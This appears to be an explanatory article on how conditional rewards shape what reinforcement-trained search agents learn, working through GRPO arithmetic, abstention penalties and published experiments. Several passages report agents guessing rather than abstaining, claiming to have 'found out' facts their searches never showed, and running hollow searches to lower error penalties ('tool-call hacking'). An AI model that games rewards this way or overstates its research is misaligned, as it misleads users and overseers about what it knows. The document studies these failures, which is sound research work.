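# Conditional rewards for tool use: how paying for correct answers and penalising unsupported guesses changes what AI agents learn

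## How tool-using agents are rewarded, and what a conditional reward changes

A language model without tools answers questions from what it learned in training. A tool-using agent is a language model that can act before it answers. It can query a search engine, run code or enlarge part of an image, then use the result to decide what to do next. Developers often train these agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, a program gives each attempt a score called the reward, and training makes the kinds of attempt that score higher more likely.

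The simplest reward is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is not. A conditional reward also depends on other things, such as whether the agent abstained, used a tool, or gathered evidence that supports its answer. Designers add these conditions because they want agents that look things up when they need to, admit when they do not know and state their confidence accurately. Whether they get such agents depends on which behaviour has the highest expected reward. This is often not the behaviour they intended, but they can frequently find the mismatch before training with a few lines of arithmetic.

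Search agents are the clearest example. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts them with retrieval-augmented generation, an older method in which the system fetches documents once and the model answers from them. A search agent has to decide when to search, how to word the query and how to use the results, and reinforcement learning can shape all of these decisions.

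### One question from start to finish

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, trained models from the Qwen2.5 family to search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The prompt instructs the model to reason first, search if it lacks knowledge, and answer once it needs no more information. When the model writes a query between two special markers, the software pauses it, runs the search, adds the top three passages to the text and lets the model continue. The loop stops when the model writes an answer or has used its four actions. The whole record, from the first line of reasoning to the final answer, is called a trajectory.

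One question that Jin and colleagues gave their agent asked for the city and state of birth of the singer behind a women's fragrance called Curious. The agent wrote that it first had to identify the singer, then searched for the fragrance and got a passage naming Britney Spears. It searched for her birthplace and got a passage naming McComb, Mississippi. It ran a third search, on McComb, which added nothing the question required, and answered "McComb, Mississippi". A model they had trained in a similar way but without a search engine identified the singer as Beyoncé and answered "Houston".

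A grading program extracts the final answer and compares it, as a string of characters, with a reference answer. McComb earns 1 and Houston earns 0. Under this correctness-only reward, "I don't know" would also have earned 0, and nothing earlier in the trajectory affects the score. Jin and colleagues interpret the superfluous third search as the agent verifying its own conclusion, but it may equally have been waste. Either way, the agent had no reason to avoid it, because, as *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) points out, a reward based only on the final answer doesn't penalise needless tool calls if the answer is right.

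String comparison is also a crude way to grade answers. When asked for the title of the rock band Weezer's debut album, the agent found a passage describing a self-titled album often referred to as "The Blue Album" and answered "Weezer". The reference answer was "The Blue Album", so a well-supported answer counted as a failure.

### From a score to a changed model

A reward does nothing until a training algorithm turns it into changes in the model. A common choice is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second model to predict how well an attempt will go and measures the attempt against that prediction. GRPO drops the second model. It samples several attempts at the same question and measures each one against the others. (Jin and colleagues used PPO by default and tried GRPO, with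 groups of five, as an alternative.) The measure is the advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose an agent makes four attempts at the fragrance question. One finds the answer, one abstains and two are wrong. Under the correctness-only reward, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.433, so the successful attempt gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. The right-hand columns repeat the calculation with wrong answers scored −1 instead of 0.

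| Attempt | Reward, correctness only | Advantage | Reward, errors cost 1 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches twice, answers McComb, Mississippi | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.51 |
| Replies that it does not know | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | +0.30 |
| Answers Houston without searching | 0 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |
| Runs a useless search, answers New Orleans | 0 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |

The algorithm raises the probability of the text in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest, in proportion to the advantage. It limits the size of each change and pulls the model back towards a reference copy to limit drift. Changing only the score for the two wrong attempts makes training mildly encourage abstaining, which it discouraged before.

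In the basic version, every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model wrote in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a pointless third search in a successful attempt is reinforced as strongly as the two useful ones. Jin and colleagues leave text from the search engine out of the update because the model did not write it. This raised their 7-billion-parameter model's average exact-match score across seven question sets from 0.343 to 0.431.

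Because each attempt is compared only with others in its group, the model learns nothing from a question on which every attempt gets the same score. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two attempts at a question, one that abstains and one that makes something up. If the reward gives the same score to everything except a correct answer, both attempts have an advantage of zero, and training does not favour the abstention. If the abstention instead scores 0 and the fabrication −1, their advantages become +1 and −1.

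Dividing by the standard deviation has a side effect too, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes: it enlarges advantages on questions where nearly all the attempts succeed or nearly all fail. In a group of four with three correct answers, each correct one gets +0.58. A lone correct answer gets +1.73, the largest value a group of four can produce. If that lone success was a lucky guess at a hard question, the guess receives three times the push of a routine success on an easy one. (The same division can also cancel the size of a penalty for errors, as Yang, Zeng and Li (2026), in *EchoSpec*, show.)

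### What a single correct answer can hide

Four agents that all reply "McComb, Mississippi" each earn a reward of 1, even if they reached the answer in different ways. The first saw the fact many times in training and recalls it reliably. The second looked it up, as the agent above did, so its answer is supported. The third has no idea who made the perfume, guesses a Southern pop star and a Southern town, and happens to be right. The fourth searches for "women's perfume", gets a page on the history of scent that doesn't help, and then makes the same guess as the third.

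An agent has grounds for its answer if it remembers the answer or looks it up, but not if it guesses blindly. A search that finds nothing useful before the guess gives the agent no more grounds, though it makes the trajectory look like research. Such searches are a problem for anyone who wants to reward tool use, because a program that counts tool calls will count them too.

Real trajectories are often hard to classify, even for a person reading them. Search-R1 was asked whether the baseball executive Jed Hoyer or John William Henry II is older. It found that Henry was born in 1949, searched for Hoyer's birth date, and then stated that Hoyer was born on December 7, 1973. The passage on Hoyer that Jin and colleagues print contains no birth date. The date may have been in text they trimmed, come from the model's memory, or been made up. The model's answer, that Henry is older, was correct and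 counted as a success.

In another trajectory from the same collection, an agent was asked which award the expansion of the magazine article "Is Google Making Us Stoopid?" had been a finalist for. It searched three times in almost the same words and each time got an encyclopedia entry on the article, with nothing in the printed text about an award. It answered "National Magazine Award". The reference answer was the Pulitzer Prize, so it earned 0, but it would have earned 1 if it had guessed the Pulitzer after the same searches.

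It helps to distinguish accuracy, calibration and honesty. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the agent gets right. Calibration is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) illustrates calibration with a weather forecaster, an analogy borrowed from the statistician Philip Dawid. If the forecaster is calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Honesty here means not claiming more than one has grounds for.

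An agent can be accurate, calibrated or free of overclaiming without having the other two qualities. If it gets nine questions in ten right and states its wrong tenth answer just as confidently, it is accurate but overclaims on the tenth. If it attaches "30% sure" to every answer and is right 30% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell the right answers from the wrong ones. An agent that declines every question never overclaims, but it is useless.

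An agent can overclaim about its research as well as its answer. When Search-R1 was asked who directed a film starring two particular actors, it retrieved a passage about the director Sam Peckinpah that, as printed, mentions neither actor. It then wrote that it had "found out" that both starred in Peckinpah's *The Wild Bunch*. The answer was wrong, but the claim to have found this out would have been unfounded even if the answer had been right.

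Training can raise accuracy while making overclaiming worse. Wei and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, without retrieval, on a reward that treated abstentions and errors alike. Its average accuracy on four benchmarks was 28.6%, against 22.7% for the same model with prompting only, so it would rank higher on a leaderboard based on accuracy. Wrong answers also rose, from 61.4% to 70.6% of all questions. Both could rise because abstentions fell from about 16% to under 1%.

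### The answering threshold

Kalai and colleagues explain that result by comparing it to school exams. A student who gets a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong or blank one should never leave a blank. They show that under the same binary grading, abstaining is never a model's best response, whatever probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine graded this way and gave no credit for "I don't know". Adding a search engine does not remove the incentive, because when a search fails to produce a confident answer, guessing still has a higher expected score than saying "I don't know".

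The remedy is old, and several national exams have used it: take points off for errors. Let a correct answer earn +1, an abstention 0 and an error −λ, and let p be the chance that the agent's best answer is right. Answering then earns, on average,

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−λ) = p(1 + λ) − λ.

Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays when p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). That fraction is the answering threshold.

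With λ = 0, the correctness-only case, the threshold is 0, so a guess with any chance of being right has a positive expected reward. With λ = 0.1, the value Yang and colleagues used to train search agents, the threshold is 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09, so a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right still has a slightly positive expected reward. With λ = 1, the threshold is 0.5. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) suggests that developers set λ according to how serious a mistake would be, with 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, where the agent would need to be 99% sure to answer.

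To make an agent answer only when its confidence is above t, a developer can set the penalty at t/(1 − t), which is 9 points for t = 0.9 and 3 points for t = 0.75. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for the latter, which does not follow from their formula.) They propose stating the threshold in the instructions for each question. A model that knows the threshold can adapt to it, so one model can do well at every setting. An unstated penalty forces a trade-off, and developers will disagree about which one to make. Kalai and colleagues use the term "behavioral calibration" for a model's ability to answer whenever its confidence is above the stated threshold and abstain otherwise. This does not require the model to give its confidence as a percentage.

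*TIAR* (2026) objects that the popular choice of λ = 1 fixes the threshold at 0.5 however hard the training questions are. It instead varies the reward for abstaining: +1 when all the attempts at a question fail, 0 when half succeed and −1 when all succeed. This leaves the break-even point at 0.5 but widens the gap in expected reward between answering and abstaining on questions far from that point. When the penalty for a mistake equals the reward for a correct answer, 0.5 is the right threshold regardless of difficulty.

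This kind of penalty separates knowledge from luck without anyone inspecting the evidence. Suppose an agent knows the answer to some questions and gets 95% of them right. On the others, it picks among ten plausible candidates and gets 10% right. With no penalty for wrong answers (λ = 0), an answer is worth 0.95 points on average when the agent knows and 0.10 when it guesses, so it answers everything. With a one-point penalty (λ = 1), the values are +0.90 and −0.80. A lucky guess still earns a full point, but in ten guesses the agent gains one point on average and loses nine.

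This assumes that the agent can tell the two sorts of question apart. If it can't, it must use one policy for both. With equal numbers of each sort, its overall chance of being right is 0.525. At λ = 1, answering everything earns an average of 0.05 per question, so the agent keeps guessing. At λ = 2, answering everything loses an average of 0.425 per question, so the agent abstains even on questions it would usually answer correctly.

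*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model, on grade-school math problems without tools. The prompt let the model reply that it did not know. Before training, it was right on 70.1% of the problems it answered, so the break-even penalty, at which answering and abstaining earn the same reward on average, was λ = 2.34. When the penalty was a quarter or four fifths of that, the trained model abstained on 1% to 3% of 500 held-out problems, compared with 2% before training. When the penalty was four times break-even, it abstained on at least 99% in both runs, including every problem it had solved in all eight samples before training. Under both the low penalties and the high one, the model did not learn to separate the problems it could solve from those it could not.

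With the penalty at 1.25 times break-even, the model kept answering because its accuracy on the training problems it answered rose past the required 75% within 40 steps. The outcome depended on whether its accuracy reached the threshold before it stopped answering. A test of one small model on one set of problems is weak evidence about larger agents, but the all-or-nothing pattern is expected from the arithmetic when a model estimates its chance of being right poorly. Yang and colleagues note that their formula describes the best policy for an agent with a given chance of being right, but does not guarantee that training will produce an agent that estimates that chance well.

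### Going easier on errors that follow a search

A flat penalty already gives an agent a reason to search when the search might change p. Take λ = 1 and an agent with p = 0.4, which does best to abstain if it cannot search. Suppose a search finds good evidence half the time, raising p to 0.95, and otherwise leaves p unchanged. If the agent searches, then answers when it finds good evidence and abstains when it doesn't, it averages 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.45, with no bonus for using the tool.

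Designers may still want to penalise some errors less than others. An agent that researched a question and got it wrong seems less at fault than one that never looked, and the Weezer case shows that a grader will sometimes penalise a well-supported answer. They could give +1 for any correct answer, 0 for abstaining, −1 for an error without evidence, and only −0.25 for an error after a search. The table gives the average reward when the search is hollow, meaning that it leaves p unchanged.

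| Chance of being right (p) | Answer directly | Hollow search, then answer | Most profitable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.80 | −0.125 | Abstain |
| 0.20 | −0.60 | 0 | Abstain or search and guess (equal) |
| 0.40 | −0.20 | +0.25 | Search and guess |
| 0.50 | 0 | +0.375 | Search and guess |
| 0.80 | +0.60 | +0.75 | Search, then answer |
| 0.95 | +0.90 | +0.94 | Search, then answer |

At p = 0.4, a direct guess has an expected reward of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so an agent that could only answer or abstain should abstain. After a search that taught it nothing, the same guess has an expected reward of 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.25 = +0.25. The search lowers the answering threshold from 0.5 to 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, and between those two figures an agent that should admit ignorance gets a higher expected reward by running a query and guessing. Above 0.5 it should simply answer, but searching first still raises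 its expected reward by reducing the penalty for a wrong answer. Under a correctness-only reward, these needless calls would make no difference to the expected reward.

The smaller penalty for wrong answers after a search also helps the least useful searches most. It raises the expected reward by 0.75 × (1 − p), where p is the agent's chance of answering correctly after the search. That is 0.45 points at p = 0.4 and less than 0.04 points at p = 0.95. GRPO makes this worse on questions that the agent always gets wrong. If half the attempts in a group guess directly and half guess after a search that finds nothing useful, their rewards are −1 and −0.25, and their advantages are −1 and +1. Training then reinforces a useless search followed by a wrong answer.

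The obvious fix is to reduce the penalty for a wrong answer only when the search found evidence for it. After a search that found none, the guess at p = 0.4 again has an expected reward of −0.2, so abstaining is better. But a person or program then has to judge the evidence, which is harder than checking that a search took place. When asked who won a particular season of the television contest *The Rap Game*, Search-R1 searched for the winner of season 2, got a passage about the winner of the second season of another show, *Flavor of Love*, and gave that person's name. A rule that checks only for a search would deduct 0.25 points for this error, while a rule that checks for support would deduct the full point if the judge noticed that the passage was about the wrong programme. If agents can satisfy the judge with irrelevant passages, this can lead to tool-call hacking, in which they make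 calls that earn reward while the answer does not depend on what the tools returned.

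## Search agents rewarded only for correct answers

Most leading search agents still learn from a reward that depends only on whether the answer is correct, according to *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026). Search-R1, whose trajectories appear above, is an early and much-studied example, and ReSearch, also from 2025, is another.

Jin and colleagues trained Search-R1 on a merged dataset of Natural Questions, which collects questions people typed into Google, and HotpotQA, which contains multi-hop questions, whose answers depend on facts from more than one article. The prompt makes searching optional and does not mention that the model might not know the answer.

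Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ReSearch*, trained 7- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on 19,938 multi-hop questions from a set called MuSiQue. Their prompt also makes search optional and says nothing about abstaining. The reward is slightly more generous than exact match:

- the F1 score of the answer, if that is above 0
- 0.1, if the F1 score is 0 but the output follows the required format
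- 0 otherwise.

F1 measures word overlap with the reference answer. It is the harmonic mean of the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference and the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. On the fragrance question, "Jackson, Mississippi" would score 0.5 for getting the state right. "I don't know" would score 0.1, the same as any wrong answer that shares no words with the reference. Partial credit therefore gives the agent another reason to guess.

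Neither reward gives extra credit for searching, but the agents learned to search anyway because searching makes a correct answer more likely on these questions. In both projects, accuracy and the number of searches per question rose during training. Search-R1 achieved an average exact-match score of 0.431, compared with 0.276 for the best 7-billion-parameter model trained without a search engine. On MuSiQue, the 7-billion-parameter ReSearch agent reached 22.3%, while the best prompting method reached 8.7%. This reward works fairly well if the only aim is an agent that looks things up when a question requires it.

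A reward for correct answers does not directly assess the agent's reasoning between searches. Chen and colleagues print a trajectory in which the agent had to find who won the 2018 presidential election in the country where Martín Ramírez Pech's party operates. The first search returned a different Martín Ramírez. The agent identified the mismatch and searched again with a better query. This search returned passages about Mexican politicians and the country's Labor Party, but none of the printed excerpts mentions Pech. The agent wrote that Pech belonged to the Labor Party, looked up the Mexican election and gave the right name. Chen and colleagues rightly present the trajectory as an example of self-correction, but the reward also reinforced the claim about Pech's party, for which the agent seems to have had no evidence.

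### What happened to "I don't know"

*BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the ReSearch agent that Chen and colleagues had trained from it. Both were given 80 multi-hop questions and a prompt that told them to output "I DON'T KNOW" if their reasoning could not solve the question. The original model got 33 right and 32 wrong, and abstained on 15. The trained agent got 41 right and 36 wrong, and abstained on 3. Accuracy rose from 41.25% to 51.25%, while abstentions fell from 18.75% to 3.75% (the paper prints 3.65%, but 3 of 80 is 3.75%). Precision, the share of attempted answers that were correct, rose only from 50.76% to 53.24%.

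The extra line in the prompt strongly affects whether a model abstains. In a larger test by Liu and colleagues, the untrained model had identical accuracy and precision on all four question sets when the prompt lacked that line, which means it never abstained. With the line, it abstained on about 15% of the HotpotQA questions. We can therefore infer little about an agent's reward if it never says "I don't know" under a prompt that doesn't offer the option.

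Yang and colleagues ran a better-controlled test by doing the training themselves. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with Search-R1's recipe and exact-match reward, using a prompt that permits the reply "ABSTAIN". They tested it on held-out questions whose evidence they had deleted from the corpus. To check that no evidence remained, they searched for the question, the answer and the original passage, hid any related passages that still stated the answer, and discarded questions if they couldn't hide every such passage. Within 100 training steps, abstention on these questions fell from 47% to between 3% and 14% in three separate runs.

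The abstention rate fell less in the released Search-R1. Under a prompt that permits abstention, its rate was 5 to 15 percentage points lower than its base model's on each of seven ordinary question sets. On questions with deleted evidence, it abstained 36.6% of the time, compared with 49.2% for the base model. Under its own prompt, Search-R1 abstained on 0.2% of the questions with deleted evidence.

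*Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) independently tested the released Search-R1 agent on 557 questions whose source articles had been removed. With its own prompt, the agent abstained on none of them. When the search results were replaced with a message that the tool had found nothing reliable, it abstained on under 1%. When the message also suggested answering "unknown", it abstained on 4–5%.

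Claude Opus 5.5, a far stronger model, also rarely abstained after the plain message (on under 5% of the questions). But it answered more than 40% of them correctly from memory, compared with about 5% for Search-R1. Answering nearly every question is therefore a much worse habit in a model that knows as little as Search-R1.

### Why abstaining loses

Every question in these training sets has an answer, so abstaining is never rewarded. In the earlier group of four attempts at the fragrance question, the abstention got the same advantage as each wrong answer, −0.58. The advantages of the three attempts that gave an answer add up to about +0.58, because one answer was right. Training therefore favours answering over abstaining, even though two of the three answers were wrong. If no attempt is correct, nothing changes, so a group can never make abstaining more likely.

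This may also explain why the released Search-R1 kept more of its abstentions than the model that Yang and colleagues trained. A reward can only discourage behaviour that an agent tries. Search-R1's own prompt didn't offer the option to abstain, so the agent would seldom have abstained during training and there was little to penalise. A prompt that offers "ABSTAIN" produces plenty of abstentions for the algorithm to reduce. This can't be the whole explanation, because ReSearch was also trained without the option and still abstained on only 3 of the 80 questions.

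A trajectory from Liu and colleagues gives an idea of what takes the place of an abstention. They had trained a 14-billion-parameter agent on correctness alone, and asked it where the director of the film *Winds of the Pampas* was born. After one search the agent wrote, correctly, that the results did not mention the film. It searched again and got another passage about Ralph Pappier, an Argentine director who had also come up the first time. It then wrote that it could "see" that Pappier had directed the film, looked up his birthplace and answered "Shanghai, China". The agent had noticed the gap in its evidence, and answered regardless. (The reference answer is "Italian", which isn't a place, so the grader would probably have rejected a correct town as well.)

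### The same loss without a search engine

Training with a correctness-only reward can make models less likely to decline unanswerable questions even when they don't use search. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, with no tools and a correctness-only reward. They told the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. After training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 8% of a set of unanswerable word problems, down from 30% before training. The other three models each declined at most 1%.

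In one of Shi and colleagues' test problems, someone erases one number from a run of consecutive integers on a blackboard. The researchers had removed the statement that the run begins with 1, so the problem had no unique solution. The trained model assumed that there were 18 numbers, worked through the algebra and answered 37.

The second experiment is more informative because it isolates the effect of rewarding abstention. It replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the point. The reward for answerable problems stayed the same, so a wrong answer to one still scored no worse than an abstention. Qwen2.5-7B then declined 81% of the unanswerable word problems, compared with 1% after ordinary training. Its accuracy fell from 90% to 88% on grade-school problems and from 55% to 47% on a small set of harder competition problems.

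It is less clear how much the models learned about their own limits. The same Qwen2.5-7B declined 94% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, which Shi and colleagues take as a sign that it had learned to recognise what it doesn't know. But all five of their answerable test sets were mathematical, so the model may instead have begun to decline factual questions in general. The smallest model declined only 4% of the word problems.

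### Stopping at the first answer

An agent rewarded only for correct answers has little to gain from checking a second source if the first passage that states an answer is usually right. Skipping the check is reasonable when the agent searches a clean copy of Wikipedia, but it is a poor policy where many pages repeat the same mistake.

In a test with 1,114 multi-hop questions, Yang and colleagues left the true evidence in the corpus and added up to eight paraphrased passages giving the same false answer. One question asked when the person for whom William Flannery worked as an architect had entered publishing. That person was William Randolph Hearst, who entered publishing in 1887. Search-R1 searched for Flannery's client, retrieved three planted passages that gave the year as 1890, and answered 1890 without looking up Hearst.

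Across five base models and seven released agents, adding eight copies of a false answer to the corpus overturned 58–73% of the answers that had been correct on the clean corpus. Search-R1's average number of searches fell from 2.49 to 1.89. With eight copies of the *true* answer, the average fell to 1.91, so the agent stopped searching sooner because it found a stated answer, whether or not that answer was true.

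The false copies work largely by keeping agents from retrieving the original passage. On questions the agents had previously got right, they retrieved the original 53–72% of the time with one false copy in the corpus, but only 20–31% with eight. They switched to the false answer in 70–85% of cases when they missed the original, compared with 25–34% when they retrieved it.

How much of this is the reward's fault? Some, but probably not most. With eight copies, Search-R1 switched on 66% of the questions it had answered correctly, against 61% for its base model. Exact-match training raised the figure from 59% to 68% in another Qwen2.5-7B run, but lowered it from 70% to 67% for Llama-3.1-8B. Training on correctness didn't create the weakness so much as fail to remove it. Nor is more searching enough. When Yang and colleagues forced Search-R1 to search at least three times, it found the original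 about twice as often, yet still switched in 56% of cases. They report that agents spent the extra searches looking up the false answer, and that some sided with the copies even after retrieving the original. (They went on to train an agent specifically to search past the copies.)

### Did correct answers replace the abstentions?

An agent that used to say "I don't know" and now gives the right answer has improved, so a lower abstention rate after training with a correctness-only reward may reflect a more capable agent. To test this, the table splits all questions into right, wrong and abstained, under prompts that permitted abstention. The figures from Yang and colleagues are approximate because they are derived from average accuracy and precision over seven question sets.

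| Comparison, before → after training | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReSearch, 80 questions (Liu and colleagues) | 41.3 → 51.3 | 40.0 → 45.0 | 18.8 → 3.8 |
| Released Search-R1 (Yang and colleagues) | 28.8 → 34.3 | 41.3 → 43.7 | 29.9 → 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, exact-match training (Yang and colleagues) | 28.8 → 36.5 | 41.3 → 61.6 | 29.9 → 1.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, exact-match training (Yang and colleagues) | 26.8 → 41.7 | 67.6 → 56.0 | 5.6 → 2.3 |

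The defence holds completely for Llama. The untrained model rarely abstained, so training could not make it abstain much less, and the trained model gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

The same pattern holds fairly well for ReSearch, where the trained agent gave eight more right answers and four more wrong ones on 80 questions. It scores higher than the untrained agent unless the penalty for an error is more than twice the reward for a correct answer, in which case both agents would do better by never answering. The sample is small, and these are net changes, so some abstentions may have become errors while earlier errors became correct answers. Search-R1 shows a similar change, with right answers up 5.5 points and wrong answers up 2.4 points.

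Training made Yang and colleagues' Qwen model answer more often but less reliably. Abstentions fell by 28 percentage points, while right answers rose by 7.7 points and wrong answers by 20.3. Precision, the share of attempted answers that were right, fell from 41.1% to 37.2%. If a right answer earns one point and an abstention earns zero, the untrained model scores higher once a wrong answer loses more than about 0.38 points. Even that penalty is low enough to make answering worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above 0.28.

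Every model that Yang and colleagues tested abstained only 5 to 10 points more often when the evidence was missing from the corpus than when it was there. This suggests that much of the abstaining had little to do with whether an answer was available, but it doesn't show that the lost abstentions had little value. An agent that hasn't found the evidence may be right to abstain even when the corpus contains it. The untrained Qwen model correctly answered fewer than one in five of the questions with intact evidence, so many of its abstentions on them may have been justified.

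The trained agent should be compared with one that gains the same skill and still abstains when it should, because the untrained model is too low a standard. Liu and colleagues got much closer to such an agent by rewarding some abstentions, with slightly lower accuracy. The defence of rewarding only correct answers is weakest on questions whose evidence has been deleted, which an agent can get right only from memory or by luck. On those questions, one run of exact-match training cut Qwen2.5-7B's abstention rate from 49.2% to 1.4%.

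## Search agents paid to say "I don't know"

A correctness-only reward trains search agents not to abstain, because an abstention scores no better than an error. The obvious remedy is to score abstentions above errors, but an agent may then learn to abstain for the reward before it has learned to search, because finding answers takes practice and saying "I don't know" does not.

### A reward with three levels

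TruthRL, Wei and colleagues' training method, gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. They compare it with a binary reward that gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. In a group of one abstention and one error, only TruthRL scores the abstention higher than the error.

In larger groups, an abstention scores above the group average whenever errors outnumber correct answers. In the fragrance example, the abstention had a positive advantage in a group with one correct answer and two errors. The advantage changes sign where correct answers and errors are equally common, which is the answering threshold of 0.5. Wei and colleagues are therefore not quite right to say that every group containing both an abstention and a correct answer penalises abstaining.

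Wei and colleagues trained their models on CRAG, a collection of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. In half the experiments, the model received retrieved documents with each question but could not run its own searches. With documents and the binary reward, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 47.9% right and 50.1% wrong. With documents and the three-level reward, it averaged 37.6% right and 14.6% wrong, and abstained on the rest. The three-level reward therefore gave about 10 fewer correct answers and about 35 fewer errors per 100 questions, which is an improvement if an error does more than 0.29 times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

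Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG. With a reward of −0.5, which puts the confidence threshold for answering at 0.25, the model abstained on 15.4% of questions. That share rose to 24.0% at 0 and 33.7% at +0.5, where the threshold is 0.75. Precision rose from 68% to 74% to 76%, while accuracy fell from 57.7% to 56.6% to 50.5%. They prefer 0, but their comparison favours it because they judge by accuracy minus error rate, the measure that version was trained to maximise.

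The grader mattered more than any of these settings. Wei and colleagues normally used a language model to judge answers. When they replaced it with a simple rule-based check, the trained model got nothing right and abstained on about 96% of questions. A strict grader rejects correct answers worded differently from the reference, so errors seem to outnumber correct answers and abstaining looks like the better choice.

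### Abstention collapse

Fixed three-level rewards can produce the same result even with a good grader. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to answer Natural Questions without search. In their least stable setting, with a batch size of 64, the model soon abstained on every question. With larger batches, accuracy still dropped early in training, but the collapse was only partial.

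Gao and colleagues trace the problem to groups that contain errors and abstentions but no correct answer. Among the groups that affect how often the model abstains, these are the most common early in training. If abstaining scores more than an error, it always has a positive advantage in these groups. As the model abstains more, it produces fewer correct answers for training to reinforce. Once every attempt in a group abstains, they all get the same score and the advantages are zero. If this happens on every question, the model stops learning, even if it could have answered some of them.

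Making the reward for abstaining smaller doesn't help much. Yang and colleagues prove that when k of the G attempts in a group abstain and the rest are wrong, the size of the gap between the two rewards cancels out when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Each abstention has an advantage of √((G − k)/k) and each error −√(k/(G − k)). With 4 abstentions among 16 attempts, the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58 whether an abstention scores a full point more than an error or a hundredth of a point more. When they trained search agents this way with a penalty of only 0.1 for errors, abstention on answerable questions reached 61–79% within 50 steps.

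A high abstention rate can be a sensible response to the reward when a model is usually wrong if it answers, as Gao and colleagues' Qwen model was before three-level training. It got 23.0% of Natural Questions right and 44.5% wrong. After training, it got 11.9% right and 5.1% wrong, and abstained on 83%. With a point for each correct answer and a point off for each error, its score rose from −21.5 to +6.8 per 100 questions. But the model missed a chance to improve, since it reached 37.0% accuracy when trained with a correctness-only reward.

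### A separate reward for each question

*To Answer or to Abstain* tests these rewards on an agent that runs its own searches. Its method, AWA-RL, gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an error and a variable amount r for abstaining. An answer with probability p of being right has an average reward of p, so answering is better than abstaining when p is greater than r. (The three-level reward is equivalent to setting r to 0.5, because adding 1 to each score and halving it gives 1, 0.5 and 0.) The agent, built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could take up to 20 turns to search Wikipedia, and its prompt allowed it to reply "not enough information".

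With a fixed r, an agent can easily collapse into refusing almost every question. When trained from scratch with r = 0.05, the agent refused 99.9% of questions and got none right. Answering was clearly the better policy, because it earns more reward on average whenever the agent has more than a 5% chance of being right, and the same training with r = 0 produced an agent that got 49.3% of questions right.

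GRPO's division by the standard deviation probably explains much of this. In a group with 4 abstentions and 12 errors, each abstention has an advantage of +1.73. If one of those errors becomes a correct answer, each abstention's advantage drops to −0.10. One group without a correct answer therefore encourages abstaining about as strongly as 17 groups with a single correct answer discourage it. This comparison ignores the correct answer's own advantage of +3.86, which also makes abstaining less likely, but an untrained agent has few correct answers to reinforce.

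A cold start prevents the complete collapse. Before reinforcement learning, the agent was trained to imitate 5,000 successful search trajectories from a stronger model, after which it got 53.0% of questions right. After reinforcement learning with r fixed at 0.2, it refused to answer 23.9% of questions. Raising r to 0.8 increased refusals to only 44.1%. Precision at that setting was 74.7%, although answering has a higher expected reward than refusing only when the agent is more than 80% likely to be right.

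AWA-RL replaces the fixed amount with one that depends on the question:

r = 1 − p^γ

Here p is the share of attempts at the question that an earlier version of the agent got right, with a minimum of 0.05. The exponent γ, called the "courage" factor, is between 0 and 1, and lower values reduce the reward for abstaining. With γ = 0.2, the reward for abstaining is 0.45 on a question the agent gets right one time in 20, 0.13 on one it gets right half the time, and 0.02 on one it gets right nine times in ten.

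If p is still accurate, an answer is right with probability p whatever the value of γ, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when p exceeds 1 − p^γ. The threshold is 0.5 for γ = 1 and about 0.25 for γ = 0.2. *To Answer or to Abstain* instead compares p^γ with 1 − p^γ, which would put the threshold for γ = 0.2 at only 0.03, but that comparison does not follow from the reward.

A correction then moves r up or down for the whole batch. The program averages 1 − p^γ over the batch to get an expected refusal rate and compares it with the actual rate. r falls towards −1 as refusals approach 100% and rises towards 1 as they approach zero. For example, a question with p = 0.5 and γ = 0.2 starts with r at 0.13. Suppose the expected refusal rate for its batch is 20%. If the agent refuses 60% of the time, r drops to −0.44, which makes refusing worse than being wrong. If it refuses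 10% of the time, r rises to 0.56, which makes refusing better than answering.

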